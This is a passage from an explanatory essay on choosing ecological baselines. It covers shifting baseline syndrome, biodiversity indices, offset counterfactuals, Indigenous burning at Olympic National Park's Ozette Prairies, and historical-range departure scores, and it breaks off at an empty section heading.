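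The Songhua River at Harbin, in northeastern China, is a real example of a similar pattern. *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery* (Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues, 2025) gives official counts of 79 fish species in the 1970s, 56 in 1990 and 34 in 2000. The count had risen to 64 by 2020, after the water became cleaner and managers restocked the river. The 2020 count is 81% of the 1970s count, 114% of the 1990 count and 188% of the 2000 count.

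Such differences cause disputes. *Changing perceptions*, from ICES, the council that coordinates marine research in the North Atlantic, mentions regions where people argue over whether marine mammals have become abnormally numerous. Without knowing how many there were before hunting, nobody can say whether these animals are overabundant or still recovering.

### Pauly's argument

In *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995), the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly argued that fisheries scientists take the stocks and species they find at the start of their careers as the baseline. By the time the next generation starts work, the stocks are smaller, and that becomes the new baseline. In the invented fishery, a scientist who started in 1970 would measure losses from 40,000 tonnes and one who started in 2000 would measure them from 20,000, so neither would count the 60,000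 tonnes that disappeared before 1970.

Pauly wanted scientists to treat old accounts as evidence. One of his examples was a 1920s fisherman in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden, who was annoyed by the bluefin tuna that got tangled in his mackerel nets, since nobody there would buy the tuna. In the essay, he explained how baselines might shift but did not test whether scientists' baselines had shifted.

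Researchers now usually distinguish two mechanisms behind shifting baselines. In generational amnesia, younger people don't know what the ecosystem was like before their time because older people haven't told them. In personal amnesia, people who lived through the change forget it and believe things were always as they are now. For example, a fisher who landed big catches in 1970 may now remember them as no bigger than today's. Talking to older people could correct generational amnesia but might make personal amnesia worse.

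Papworth and colleagues, who set out this distinction in 2009, also proposed a stricter standard of evidence. Researchers must have independent data showing that the ecosystem changed, and must compare people's beliefs with those data. Disagreement between old and young people isn't enough on its own, because the old may be romanticizing their youth.

### Surveys with and without a check

Much of the evidence falls short of that standard. Soga and Gaston (2018), in *Shifting baseline syndrome*, found that most of it came from fisheries. In Mexico's Gulf of California, for example, researchers interviewed 108 fishers from three generations. Old fishers listed five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as young fishers did. On their best days, the old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper as the young ones had on theirs.

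Stocks in the Gulf had certainly fallen, but the researchers did not check the fishers' answers against separate counts of the same species. Older fishers would also name more depleted sites, and have had more chances of an exceptional day, simply because they had fished for longer. Longer careers probably can't explain a 25-fold difference, but the catches are better evidence that grouper declined than that young fishers had a false idea of the past. The interviews do give some direct evidence of that false idea, since few young fishers realized that large fish had ever been common.

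At Arraial do Cabo in Brazil, 73% of the older fishers who used beach nets said that people had overexploited a certain species of shark. Beginners thought the shark was naturally rare there, according to *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*. A manager who took the beginners' view as the baseline would mistake the loss for a natural state and see no reason to restore the shark population.

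Papworth and colleagues ran three tests. Two, among people who hunt wild animals for meat in Central Africa, were inconclusive because there was too little data on the animals. The third, in a Yorkshire village, used bird records from the previous 20 years. Older residents were better at naming the birds that had been most common at the start of that period, which is evidence of generational amnesia. Some residents thought nothing had changed and named today's common birds as the common birds of the past, which suggests personal amnesia.

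A larger British survey supports the first of these findings. Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, asked 330 people about ten bird species and compared their answers with long-term monitoring data. Older people gave answers closer to the data and were more likely to see a need to conserve three of the declining species, so the difference in memory may affect public support for conservation. But old and young people differ in other ways that could affect their support, and a survey like this can't fully separate those from memory.

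In Harbin, Gao and colleagues interviewed 42 people and then analysed 1,018 online questionnaires about green space, water quality and fish. They checked the answers against official records. The year in which people first got to know the area predicted how much they knew, but their age did not. With other factors held equal, their model implies that somebody who first got to know the area ten years later answered about 16% fewer questions correctly. People with more education or an interest in nature tended to know more, while those who relied on state-run television knew less about the area's past.

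Most people in Harbin judged the changes correctly, which is more encouraging than Pauly's argument would suggest. Many others said that conditions had simply improved, although the records show a decline and then a recovery. Gao and colleagues class this as personal amnesia if the person lived there before the recovery began in 2009. That may be too strict, because somebody who moved there in 2005 saw four years of decline and then fourteen of recovery, and could reasonably call the whole period an improvement without having forgotten anything. The official records are also sparse, though Gao and colleagues could get nothing better.

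Some studies find no difference between generations. In *Forest Degradation as a Potential Driver of Shifting Baseline Syndrome*, da Silva, Centeno-Alvarado and colleagues (2026) asked 210 people in two communities in northeastern Brazil whether ten medicinal trees and shrubs had become more or less available since their childhood. Answers did not differ by age in either community, even though the forest near one was badly degraded. Da Silva and colleagues suggest that older people had passed on what they knew.

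This result is hard to interpret. The researchers had satellite data on forest loss but no counts of the plants, so they couldn't check whether the answer the generations agreed on was correct. People could also answer only "more", "less" or "the same". If a tree had become steadily scarcer for 80 years, a woman of 80 and a man of 20 would both say "less", though she had seen four times as many years of decline.

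*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 case studies and found that younger people tend to have lower baselines for climate, natural resources, biodiversity and pollution. The difference between generations is therefore fairly well established as a general pattern. It is less certain how often this difference comes from false beliefs about the past, because so few studies have compared people's answers with good data.

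### Agencies can forget without anybody forgetting

Pauly was writing about professionals, and there is less evidence about them. *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome in environmental management?* (2021) reports interviews with 44 professionals and volunteers who monitor or set targets for birds in England. The interviewers asked about the current, maximum and target numbers of six species. Answers did not differ significantly with experience, and the effects were so small that they would hardly matter in practice even if a larger sample confirmed them.

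This is good news about individual memory, but it doesn't show that the targets are right. Professional bird managers of any age can read the same monitoring reports. If those reports begin in 1970, the managers may all agree on a baseline that leaves out earlier losses.

Most European schemes for monitoring biodiversity started late in the twentieth century, when human pressure had already passed half its present level, according to an analysis cited in Soga and Gaston's 2018 review. Late records can lead to recent baselines, as on the Dogger Bank, a large sandbank in the North Sea. People have fished there since before the sixteenth century, and its fish have declined for a long time. But according to *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions*, the British government's conservation advisers used data from the previous ten years when they set restoration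 objectives for the bank in 2012. They may have had no other systematic data, so their choice need not mean they had forgotten the earlier decline.

### Why one global index starts in 1970 and another in 1750

The Living Planet Index, which the Zoological Society of London produces with WWF, has the same difficulty. It averages the proportional changes in thousands of populations of mammals, birds, fish, reptiles and amphibians. WWF's *Living Planet Report 2024* gives an average fall of 73% between 1970 and 2020. This does not mean that 73% of the animals have gone, because a small population counts as much as a large one within the same group of species.

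The index starts in 1970 because there are too few population counts from before then. That is a good statistical reason, but it makes places that lost their wildlife early look better than places that lost it late. Suppose two fish stocks each held 100,000 tonnes in 1900 and hold 30,000 today. Fishing had reduced the first to 40,000 tonnes by 1970, while the second still held 100,000. Since 1970 the first has fallen by 25% and the second by 70%, although both have lost the same amount since 1900. The index's averaging method gives a combined fall of 53% since 1970 and 70% since 1900.

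The regional figures probably reflect this effect. The 2024 report gives a fall of 35% for Europe and Central Asia and 95% for Latin America and the Caribbean, but WWF cautions that people had already done large-scale damage to nature in Europe before 1970. Using the two figures to rank how well each region has looked after its wildlife would favour Europe, because the figures exclude that earlier damage.

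The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) usually uses a much earlier date, 1750, for its Green Status of Species, which measures how far a species has recovered. IUCN uses a later date for species that people began to affect heavily only after 1750. Assessors divide the species' range at that date into parts and check whether the species is present, viable and playing its ecological role in each. IUCN wants to compare each species with how it was before major human disruption, so that a species that has only stopped declining does not count as recovered.

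Suppose a fish lived in ten bays in 1750 and in five of them by 1950, and is still thriving in those five. It scores 50% against 1750 and 100% against 1950. The earlier date captures the loss, but assessors need to know where the fish lived in 1750. They can sometimes work this out from old records, bones or the habitat it needs. Counts of whole populations from that time rarely exist, which helps to explain why the Living Planet Index can't use 1750 as the Green Status can.

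### Comparing a project with a forecast

Comparing a stock with its level at a starting date shows how much it has changed, but not whether anyone's actions helped. Suppose scientists estimate that the invented stock would now be at 10,000 tonnes if the government had not limited catches in 2000. The stock is 20,000 tonnes above that counterfactual baseline because of the limits, even though it is still below its 1970 level. The Green Status includes a similar comparison, between a species' present score and the score it would probably have had without past conservation.

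Counterfactual baselines matter most in biodiversity offsetting. A developer who destroys habitat in one place pays to protect or restore it elsewhere, usually with the aim of "no net loss", meaning that the gains at least equal the losses. Gains can come from planting new woodland or from protecting existing woodland that would otherwise disappear. The size of the gain from protection depends on how fast the woodland would have disappeared without it.

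If woodland shrinks by a share r each year, the share that protection saves over T years is

1 − (1 − r)^T

Suppose a developer clears 10 hectares and the offset scheme looks 20 years ahead.

| Assumed loss per year | Share lost in 20 years without protection | Area to protect for "no net loss" |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2% | 58% | 17 hectares |
| 0.8% | 15% | 67 hectares |
| 0% | 0% | No area is enough |

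If officials assume a rate of 4.2% when the true rate is 0.8%, the developer protects 17 hectares but saves only about 2.6 of them. The scheme records no net loss, but there is about 7.4 hectares less woodland than there would have been with neither the development nor the offset.

Even with an accurate forecast, the scheme can record no net loss when woodland shrinks. The two sites had 27 hectares of woodland at the start and have 17 at the end, but the scheme credits the developer with saving 10 hectares that would otherwise have been lost. An official who used the original 27 hectares as a fixed baseline would record a loss of 10 hectares.

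Bull and colleagues examined this choice in *Importance of baseline specification in evaluating conservation interventions and achieving no net loss of biodiversity* (2014), using a general mathematical model and a simulation of native grassland around Melbourne. Offsets measured against a fixed baseline were less likely to achieve no net loss where biodiversity was already declining. Offsets measured against a counterfactual without development could achieve it only where biodiversity was declining, because elsewhere it was better to prevent the development. The same offset could therefore succeed or fail depending on the baseline. Whether developers complied with their obligations mattered more than uncertainty about the biodiversity trend.

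*Locking in loss* (Maron et al., 2015) examined the forecasts built into real policies. It found that every Australian jurisdiction gave credit for averted losses, but few stated the rate of decline they assumed. The rates implied by their rules were as high as 4.2% a year and, on average, more than five times as steep as the recent loss of woody vegetation. Vegetation can also decline in quality before it disappears, but the policies that separated quality from area did not assume a decline in quality fast enough to explain the gap.

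Developers save money if the forecast rate of clearing is high, because they then have to protect less land. A government can also make such a forecast come true by neglecting unprotected land. One safeguard is to have someone independent estimate the rate from similar unprotected land and correct it as new data arrive. But that land may differ from the offset site in how likely it is to be cleared. If owners mainly offer land they never intended to clear, the average rate will overstate how much land the scheme saves.

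A counterfactual baseline is also a poor goal on its own. A programme that slows a population's decline from 10% a year to 8% has clearly helped, but less than 2% of the population will remain after 50 years. Managers still have to decide what condition they want to reach, and they often choose the condition at some past date.

### Whether an older date is better

Pauly gives a good reason not to use the start of one's own career as the baseline, since that date has nothing to do with the fish, but his argument doesn't identify the right date. In the invented fishery, moving the baseline from 2000 back to 1900 takes in a century of industrial fishing, but people fished before 1900 too. Going back further leads, in many places, to landscapes that Indigenous peoples had managed for thousands of years, and eventually to a time before people arrived. Soga and Gaston warn about shifting baselines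 throughout their 2018 review, yet they say there is no single "correct" baseline.

Ecosystems also change without people. *Marine constraints as philosophical opportunities* points out that coral reefs have had different arrangements at different times, so choosing how far back to look also means choosing which reef to treat as normal. Fish stocks can fluctuate just as much. Sardine scales in the seabed off California show that the population rose and fell dramatically for centuries before industrial fishing began. If 1900 happened to be a peak for the invented stock, a manager who demanded 100,000 tonnes every year would be demanding a level the stock had never sustained.

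Older evidence is also usually weaker. The long history of the Dogger Bank's fish comes partly from witnesses' descriptions of past catches, which are hard to convert into tonnes. Suppose historians can say only that the invented stock was between 60,000 and 140,000 tonnes in 1900. Today's 30,000 tonnes would then be between 21% and 50% of the baseline. A court might reasonably hesitate to close a fishery on that evidence, and the advisers had some reason to prefer ten years of good data on the Dogger Bank.

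The data could not show how much of the stock had already been lost, and an uncertain estimate of that loss is more informative than none. Even the lowest estimate for 1900 is three times the stock of 2000. The agency can publish the whole series with its margins of error, which would let fishers and conservation groups see all three verdicts and debate the target openly.

Old records are useful even if nobody wants to restore the sea to its state in 1900. A manager who knows only the figures since 2000 might think a target of 35,000 tonnes was ambitious. The earlier figures show that the same waters once held far more fish, which lets the manager ask how many years of smaller catches would be needed to find out whether the waters could still support that many.

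## Naturalness and lands shaped by people

A baseline from before European colonization often includes Indigenous peoples' management of the land, so leaving the land alone can take it further from the baseline every year. This has probably happened on the Ozette Prairies, a group of boggy clearings in the coastal rainforest of Olympic National Park in Washington State. The Makah, whose village at nearby Cape Alava is at least 2,000 years old, have an oral tradition of burning the prairies for hunting and plant gathering. Homesteaders later settled two of the clearings, then abandoned one in the 1930s and the other in the early 1960s, after which trees spread into them.

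Bach and Conca (2004), in *Natural History of the Ahlstrom's and Roose's Prairies, Olympic National Park, Washington*, compared air photographs from 1964 and 2000. Between those years, Roose's Prairie lost 32.7% of its area to trees and Ahlstrom's lost 53.5%. Bach and Conca projected that trees would cover both within 100 years if nobody intervened. The prairies have several rare plants and at least two rare butterflies, but the invading trees are native too, so a preference for native species doesn't determine whether to intervene.

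A manager told to keep the prairies natural could either burn them, because they were open in the past, or leave them alone, because they are turning into forest without anyone's help.

### Likeness to the past and absence of control

In Davis's terms, burning serves historical continuity, while leaving the trees alone serves non-intervention. Davis argues that each aim depends on a judgement about what makes an ecosystem valuable. People who want continuity value the ecosystem's link to its state before significant human disturbance. People who want non-intervention value its independence from human purposes, so they should accept the forest even if the butterflies disappear.

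Land that is left alone doesn't always lose species. At Scar Close, a nature reserve in northern England, managers have kept livestock out since 1974 and done almost nothing else. It now has far more plant diversity than the reserve next door, where managers use grazing to maintain particular habitats. The end of farming has had the opposite effect in a park in northeastern Spain, where six species of snail or slug that need open ground have died out.

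Aplet and Cole point out in *The Trouble with Naturalness* that "absence of human influence" is ambiguous. It can mean that people have had no effect on a place, or only that nobody deliberately controls it. Their chapter, in Cole and Yung's book *Beyond Naturalness*, sorts landscapes by how closely people control them and how much the land has changed from its past condition.

| | Little human control | Close human control |
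|---|---|---|
| **Near its past condition** | Arctic National Wildlife Refuge, Alaska | Restored prairie at the University of Wisconsin |
| **Far from its past condition** | Old canal beside the Potomac, overgrown with introduced plants | City centre |

US policy took up both aims within about a year. In 1963 a committee under the biologist Starker Leopold advised the National Park Service to keep each park's plants and animals as close as possible to how they were when white people first arrived. It said managers should cull, burn or reintroduce species where necessary, and hide the signs of this work from visitors. The Wilderness Act of 1964, by contrast, protects land that is "untrammeled by man", which Aplet and Cole take to mean free from human control. Howard Zahniser, who wrote the Act, wanted managers to be "guardians, not gardeners". For decades, most managers thought they could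 pursue both aims.

At Ozette, which is legally wilderness, they could not. The park once planned to burn the clearings around the old homesteads, and three campaign groups called the plan illegal, according to *Olympic Park Plans to Set Fires in the Wilderness* by PEER, a group for public employees. A leader of one of the groups said that the Act does not allow managers to alter habitat to perpetuate "manmade landscapes". The burn would have been small. PEER put it at 17 acres (7 hectares) across both prairies, while Peninsula Daily News' *Opposition to Olympic National Park's proposed controlled burn heats up* reported three acres at Roose's Prairie. The park wanted to recover the homesteaders' landscape rather than the Makah's, so even someone who wanted the land to resemble its past could have objected to the period the park chose.

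### The pristine myth

The two aims are easier to reconcile if the land was almost untouched before Europeans arrived, but the geographer William Denevan argued in *The Pristine Myth* (1992) that by 1492 Native Americans had changed it nearly everywhere by farming, burning, hunting and building. He blamed nineteenth-century writers and painters for the belief that the land had been almost untouched.

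Denevan estimated that 53.9 million people lived in the Americas in 1492, give or take about 20%, with only 3.8 million of them in North America beyond Mexico. Diseases from Europe and Africa then killed so many people that the total fell to about 5.6 million by 1650, and fields and clearings grew over. By 1750 the hemisphere still had only about 30% of its 1492 population, and Denevan concluded that its landscape was less marked by people than it had been in 1492. In later work, presented in Art of Range's *After 1492*, he calls this a rebound towards an earlier condition, though not necessarily a full return.

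These population figures are uncertain because many people died before anyone counted them. In the 1930s and 1940s the leading estimates were only 8 to 15 million. Denevan also accepts that population size is an imperfect guide to how much people change the land. His case is stronger where records describe the land itself. In parts of northern Colombia, the first European visitors found savanna. Rainforest had replaced it by about 1750, after the Indigenous population collapsed, and by 1950 people had cleared the forest again for pasture.

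The historian Cronon (1995), in *The Trouble with Wilderness; or, Getting Back to the Wrong Nature*, examined why people found the pristine view so attractive. In the eighteenth century, English speakers mostly used "wilderness" to mean a wasteland. Romantic writers then came to see it as a place to meet God, and Americans who regretted the passing of the frontier saw it as a monument to the nation's past. Governments removed people from some of the land to fit the idea. The Blackfeet gave up part of what is now Glacier National Park on condition that they could go on hunting there, and Cronon wrote that people were still accusing them of poaching.

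Cronon wanted to protect large areas of wild land, but he objected to an ideal that places people outside nature. If their mere presence spoils nature, the ideal can't help anyone work out how to live in it well. The philosopher Hettinger, in *Valuing Naturalness in the "Anthropocene"*, has the opposite worry, that enthusiasm for a new "age of man" threatens naturalness as a value. Both can be right, since human influence comes in degrees. A forest where people gathered nuts for 5,000 years is not pristine, but it is still much more natural than a car park.

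### How much of the land people had shaped

Erle Ellis and colleagues give the broadest estimate in *People have shaped most of terrestrial nature for at least 12,000 years* (2021). Using a global reconstruction of past populations and land use, they found that people already inhabited nearly three-quarters of the Earth's land 12,000 years ago, including more than 95% of temperate woodland and 90% of tropical woodland. Most of the land that conservationists now class as wild or intact therefore has a long history of use. The reconstruction models where people lived, and Ellis and colleagues infer from this that people shaped all the land they inhabited. But a few families of hunters may have changed a forest very little.

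Studies of single places can show what people did. In Tasmania's Surrey Hills, Michael-Shawn Fletcher and colleagues used pollen, charcoal and tree rings to follow the vegetation before and after British colonization. Aboriginal people had kept the grasslands open with fire. Rainforest spread into the grass after the British removed the Aboriginal people and the burning stopped, which is good evidence that the burning had shaped the vegetation.

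The evidence from the Amazon is harder to interpret. In 2017 Carolina Levis and colleagues compared forest surveys with a map of archaeological sites. They looked at 85 woody species, such as the Brazil nut and the cacao tree, that people had domesticated to some degree before 1492. These species were five times as likely as others to be among the small group that dominates the forest, and they were more common near the sites. People may have spread these trees, but they may also have domesticated trees that were already common, or settled where useful ones grew.

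Crystal McMichael and colleagues raised another possibility, that people who used the forest after 1492 may have affected its present trees more than earlier people did. Levis's group replied with a further analysis in which the earlier effect was larger. McMichael's own fieldwork makes it risky to generalize either way, because people had evidently transformed some parts of the Amazon and barely touched others. In 2012 her team reported on soils from 55 sites in the central and western Amazon, mostly away from the big rivers. They found little charcoal, no traces of crops from before 1492, and none of the dark, fertile soil that long-lived settlements left elsewhere in the basin.

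The geographer Thomas Vale warned in 1998 that a "myth of the humanized landscape" was replacing the myth of a pristine one. Using Yosemite as his example, he argued that people had changed some places a great deal but left large areas much as they would have been without them.

Writers had often described New England's forests as open and park-like from regular burning. Denevan cites a study that found the most charcoal where Native populations were largest. However, Wyatt Oswald and colleagues reported in 2020 that pollen, charcoal and archaeological remains across the region showed that people had little effect on the forest before Europeans came, and that fire did not increase when the population grew. Because most of the region's open land dates from colonial farming, they advised managers who want pre-colonial conditions to let forests grow old, and those who want to keep open land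 to use the farming methods that created it, such as grazing and mowing.

Several researchers disagreed in print. Christopher Roos replied that the answer depends on scale, since small fires around a settlement can transform its surroundings but barely show in lake mud that collects charcoal from a wide area. His objection is fair when applied to any one valley. It gives less support to the older claim that people kept most of New England's forests open, because such widespread burning should have left more charcoal.

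At Ozette itself, the evidence that people set fires is suggestive but incomplete. Bach and Conca took cores from the wetlands and found that the site had been a wooded swamp until about 2,000 years ago, when more frequent fires removed the trees. They calculated that fires had since returned every 166 to 266 years, compared with every 1,150 to 2,380 years in similar forests nearby. Lightning rarely starts large fires on this wet coast, so they attributed the difference to people.

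But if trees can cover the prairies within a century, a fire every 200 years would have been too rare to keep them open. Small fires may have left too little charcoal to detect, or something besides fire may have slowed the trees. Even now, the wettest ground has gained few trees. The National Park Service's *Fire History* says the extent of Native burning on the peninsula is largely unknown and that there is no conclusive evidence that it created or improved the coastal prairies. Makah oral tradition is good evidence that people burned there, but it can't show exactly how much of the prairie would have become forest without burning.

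### What a baseline from just before colonization asks for

If people did keep the prairies open, restoring the conditions of 1750, for example, requires a substitute for what they did. A park that restores the same species without the burning will have to keep correcting the result. Hunting may matter in the same way. Aplet and Cole cite an argument that Native hunters once kept Yellowstone's elk scarce, in which case returning the wolves restored only one of the missing predators. This claim is more controversial than the general one about fire.

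The exact date of the baseline also matters. In the part of Colombia that Denevan describes, the target is savanna with a baseline of 1500 but rainforest with a baseline of 1750, although both dates precede industrial society. In the Americas, the 1750 baseline used by the Green Status of Species may therefore reflect ecosystems that were still recovering from the loss of the people who had managed them.

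Some ecologists avoid the problem by defining "natural" to allow for earlier human influence. One definition that Aplet and Cole quote treats land as natural if people have not affected it since roughly the time of European settlement, which would count the Makah's fires as natural but not the homesteaders'. Australian wilderness law similarly excludes only the effects of modern technology or society. The ecologist Malcolm Hunter rejects such distinctions and would call land natural only if no people had influenced it, even if it looked nothing like it did in the past.

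Hunter's definition is more consistent, but if people created the clearings at Ozette, it would make forest the natural state there, and the rare butterflies would lose their habitat. The other definition protects the butterflies, but it classes fires as natural because Native people lit them. This comes close to treating those people as part of the wildlife, which is the attitude that Denevan and Cronon criticize. A park could better justify continuing the fires on the grounds that rare species depend on open ground, the practice is very old, and the Makah have a claim to the place.

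Starting the fires again may not be enough. *Fire as a Restoration Tool in Pacific Northwest Prairies and Oak Woodlands* (Hamman, Dunwiddie and colleagues, 2011) reports that in the wider region, trees and shrubs invaded after people stopped burning in the mid-1800s. Invasive plants, moss and deep layers of dead grass now make it hard for native plants to germinate. Bach and Conca warned that fire could also harm the rare butterflies and plants at Ozette.

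Managing different areas differently is one way to limit the risk. Cole (2012), in *Beyond Naturalness*, suggests replacing naturalness with several goals, including leaving nature alone and keeping a place like its past, and assigning different goals to different areas. Hobbs, Cole and colleagues (2010) had proposed a similar mixture in *Guiding concepts for park and wilderness stewardship*. At Ozette, the park could burn part of one prairie, cut trees on another and leave a third alone. This would show which method works, but the park would have to accept losing the third prairie, and Cole's scheme does not determine which prairie that should be.

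### Burning as part of the target

Indigenous authors often object to how the choice is framed, since both options can leave Indigenous people out. Fletcher, who is Wiradjuri, wrote with colleagues in 2021 that "wilderness" is a dehumanizing idea, and that excluding people in its name has damaged places that depended on their care. They want governments to recognize Indigenous and community conservation areas in law. On this view, conservation should also sustain the people and their work.

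Some agencies now talk in similar terms. Wray and Anderson (2003), in *Restoring Indian-set fires to prairie ecosystems on the Olympic Peninsula*, argued for bringing back Native burning in Olympic National Park. Day (2026), in *A Partnership Rooted in Resilience*, reports that the park is now working with the Makah Tribe and that its vegetation manager describes the prairies as both habitat and "cultural landscapes". The first step is to survey where the rare plants grow. Clearing vegetation with the Tribe and volunteers may follow. Day, who works for the park's official charity, writes that the Makah managed the prairies with fire for thousands of years, which is more definite than the Park Service's own account.

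Oregon Metro's *Quamash Prairie prescribed burn annotated photo* (2020) shows a burn that already serves both purposes. A firefighter from the Confederated Tribes of Grand Ronde helped set it. The fire cleared invasive plants and thinned a native shrub that can take over prairies. It also burned the sticky coating off tarweed seedpods, which makes the seeds easier for Indigenous people to harvest for flour.

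Managers may act differently when a target includes people's work as well as the state of the land. A contractor with a chainsaw can meet a target of 20 hectares of open prairie, but not a target that the Makah can hunt, gather and burn there. The second target is harder to score. It also allows the Makah to change the prairie, since they may burn different places or favour different plants from one generation to the next. A park that insisted on the burning pattern of 1750 would deny the Makah the right to manage the prairie, even though it would preserve a record of their past management.

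### Lackey and Karr on the natural benchmark

Lackey (2009), in *Is Science Biased Toward Natural?*, argues that ecologists build a preference for the natural into work they present as neutral. His first example is integrity, a term he thinks misleads people as "health" does, even though a scientist can define it by native species without recommending anything. He also asks why scientists exclude introduced species when they measure biodiversity, and he considers the choice of a baseline date for restoration a decision for society. Lackey repeats the charge in *How do scientists lead people into the trap* (2025), again using integrity as an example.

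In *Natural*, a reply in the same journal issue, Karr (2009) argued that natural conditions are a benchmark and not a goal for every place. Integrity is a standard of comparison for a river, as normal body temperature is for a patient. He denied that ecologists disapprove of introduced species out of taste. Such species threaten about 40% of the species on the US endangered and threatened list and, by one estimate, cause about $120 billion of damage a year. He added that laws such as the Clean Water Act already make integrity an aim, so scientists who report on it help officials comply.

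Karr is right that a benchmark need not be a goal. Bach and Conca's figure of 53.5% is a measurement, and the park could accept it and still decide to let the forest spread. His point about the law is also strong, because a biologist who measures a river's integrity under the Clean Water Act is working towards an objective that Congress chose. He is less convincing when he defends the word "integrity" as neutral by quoting a dictionary that defines it as "an unimpaired condition", because calling something impaired is already a judgement.

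His evidence about introduced species is a good reason to control the harmful ones, but it doesn't justify treating origin as decisive. Davis describes a case in which origin nearly decided whether a species was eradicated. Conservationists on the island of São Tomé considered eradicating a cobra that they believed Portuguese settlers had brought. Historical and genetic evidence then showed that the snake was native, and it came to be considered worth protecting, although its effects on the island had not changed.

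Lackey's description of the bias also needs correcting. Hamman and colleagues call the loss of the northwestern prairies "degradation", a word he wants to keep out of scientific papers. But people made those prairies with fire, and the state that Hamman and colleagues call degraded is what grew when the burning stopped. They prefer a particular past that includes its people. Ecologists could meet most of Lackey's complaint by naming that past and reporting how far the land now is from it. At Ozette they could report two distances, one from the prairie that the Makah burned and one from the forest that would have stood there without them.

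## The historical range of variability as a target

The prairie the Makah burned at Ozette would have looked different just after a fire than a few decades later, so measuring how far today's prairie is from it still requires choosing a year. The historical range of variability, also called the natural range of variation, is the spread of conditions an ecosystem passed through in a chosen past period. It is meant to avoid the need to pick a single year. If old trees covered between 10% and 40% of a forest over several centuries, a manager using the range would accept any figure in between.

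### From one state to a range

Keane, Hessburg and colleagues (2009), in *The use of historical range and variability (HRV) in landscape management*, recount that US managers first aimed at single historical conditions. Choosing one was somewhat arbitrary, because the same fires and regrowth could have produced many others. A single condition was also hard to maintain, since a wildfire or an insect outbreak could ruin the plan. With a range as the target, managers can check a forest every ten years or so and intervene only if it has moved outside that range.

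Landres, Morgan and Swanson (1999), in *Overview of the Use of Natural Variability Concepts in Managing Ecological Systems*, give the main reason for keeping a forest within its historical range. Its species survived past conditions, so similar conditions will probably suit most of them, including beetles and fungi that nobody has studied. Ecologists call this a coarse filter because it protects many species without a separate plan for each. But a forest can have the right mix of young and old stands and still lose its whitebark pines to blister rust, an introduced disease.

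Landres and colleagues insist that no period or area is right in advance, and that managers have to choose both to suit an explicit goal and state the value judgements behind the choice. Landres and colleagues define natural conditions as "relatively unaffected by people", whereas Keane and colleagues would count Indigenous burning as part of the historical ecosystem.

A historical range can also be too permissive as a target. Some forest managers cited past fires and windstorms to justify timber targets, although storms leave the trunks on the ground and loggers remove them. Landres and colleagues also advise against using the extremes alone as limits, because a single enormous fire can set the edge of the range.

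### Reconstructing the range

A mild fire often wounds a tree without killing it. New wood grows around the scar, and researchers can date the fire by counting the rings. At Lewis Ridge, a dry Douglas-fir forest in British Columbia, the gaps between fires from 1600 to 1880 ranged from 3 to 52 years and averaged 19, according to the Government of British Columbia. A manager who burned the forest every 2 years, or every 80, would be outside the range. A manager who kept each gap between 3 and 52 years but let the average drift to 50 would also be outside it. Burning exactly every 19 years would match the average but remove the variation.

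Each kind of evidence leaves something out.

| Evidence | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fire scars | The years of fires that trees survived | Severe fires kill the trees that would have recorded them |
| Living trees, stumps and logs | The age and size of trees at a past date | Rot and later fires destroy the remains |
| Pollen and charcoal in mud | Changes over thousands of years | Nobody can tell exactly where the plants grew or burned |
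| Land surveys | The species, size and position of selected trees | Surveyors recorded only a few trees at each point |
| Aerial photographs | The pattern of whole landscapes | They are rare before 1930 |

Researchers can use photographs to estimate variation over a longer period by comparing many places instead of many dates. Hessburg's team mapped 48 small watersheds in the eastern Cascades of Washington State from photographs taken between 1938 and 1956, and used the differences among the watersheds as the historical range for any one of them. This works only if the watersheds have similar climates, soils and fires. The photographs were also taken after logging, grazing and firefighting began in the region, so they may include changes that the range is supposed to exclude.

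Most estimates of the range for whole landscapes therefore come from computer simulation. Researchers use 300 or 400 years of evidence to estimate the frequency and size of fires, then simulate a forest burning and regrowing in an unchanging climate, sometimes for thousands of years. Keane and colleagues argue that the real fires were only one possible sequence. If lightning had struck other hillsides, the forest would look different today, so the historical record alone understates the range of what could have happened.

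That is a good argument, but it means that most of the "historical" range consists of forests that never existed. Simulating thousands of years also adds no evidence about real fires. If the fire scars record only half the fires that occurred, every simulated century will have too few. The range also depends on the model's design. Researchers usually need to simulate an extra strip 3 to 5 km wide around the study area so that fires can spread in from outside. A model of lodgepole pine that leaves out the mountain pine beetle may make the range too narrow.

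### The departure score

US fire agencies compare a landscape with its reference by dividing the vegetation into classes, such as young, middle-aged and old forest. If Rᵢ is the percentage of land in class i under the reference and Cᵢ is the percentage now, then

Similarity = Σ min(Rᵢ, Cᵢ)

Departure = 100 − similarity

| Class | Reference | Now | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 20 | 60 | 20 |
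| Middle-aged | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Old | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | 100 | 100 | **60** |

The similarity is 60 and the departure is 40, which means 40% of the land would have to change class to match the reference. Agencies usually treat a departure of up to 33 as low, up to 66 as moderate and above 66 as high. They use these ratings to help decide where to thin or burn.

The reference column has a single percentage for each class, so the range has disappeared. Suppose it is the average of four dates:

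| Date | Young | Middle-aged | Old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1650, after a large fire | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| 1710 | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| 1770 | 5 | 60 | 35 |
| 1830 | 5 | 60 | 35 |
| **Average** | **20** | **50** | **30** |

Today's forest has exactly the same mix as the forest of 1650, yet its departure is 40. Keane and colleagues give a version of the formula that compares the present with each date and averages the results. Here the four similarities are 100, 50, 45 and 45, which again average 60, so the departure is still 40.

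A manager could instead ask whether each class lies between its historical minimum and maximum. Today's forest passes that test, but it fails if the limit is one standard deviation from the mean, because 60% young forest is too far above the mean of 20%. Keane and colleagues note that some applications have used one standard deviation and others the 10th and 90th percentiles.

The number of classes also affects the departure score. If half of the middle-aged forest in the reference is open and half is dense, but all of it is dense today, splitting that class raises the departure from 40 to 45. Keane and colleagues say that more classes tend to lower the departure. That can happen if a more detailed model also simulates a different reference, but splitting classes on a fixed map can only raise the score or leave it unchanged.

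### A different period or a different map

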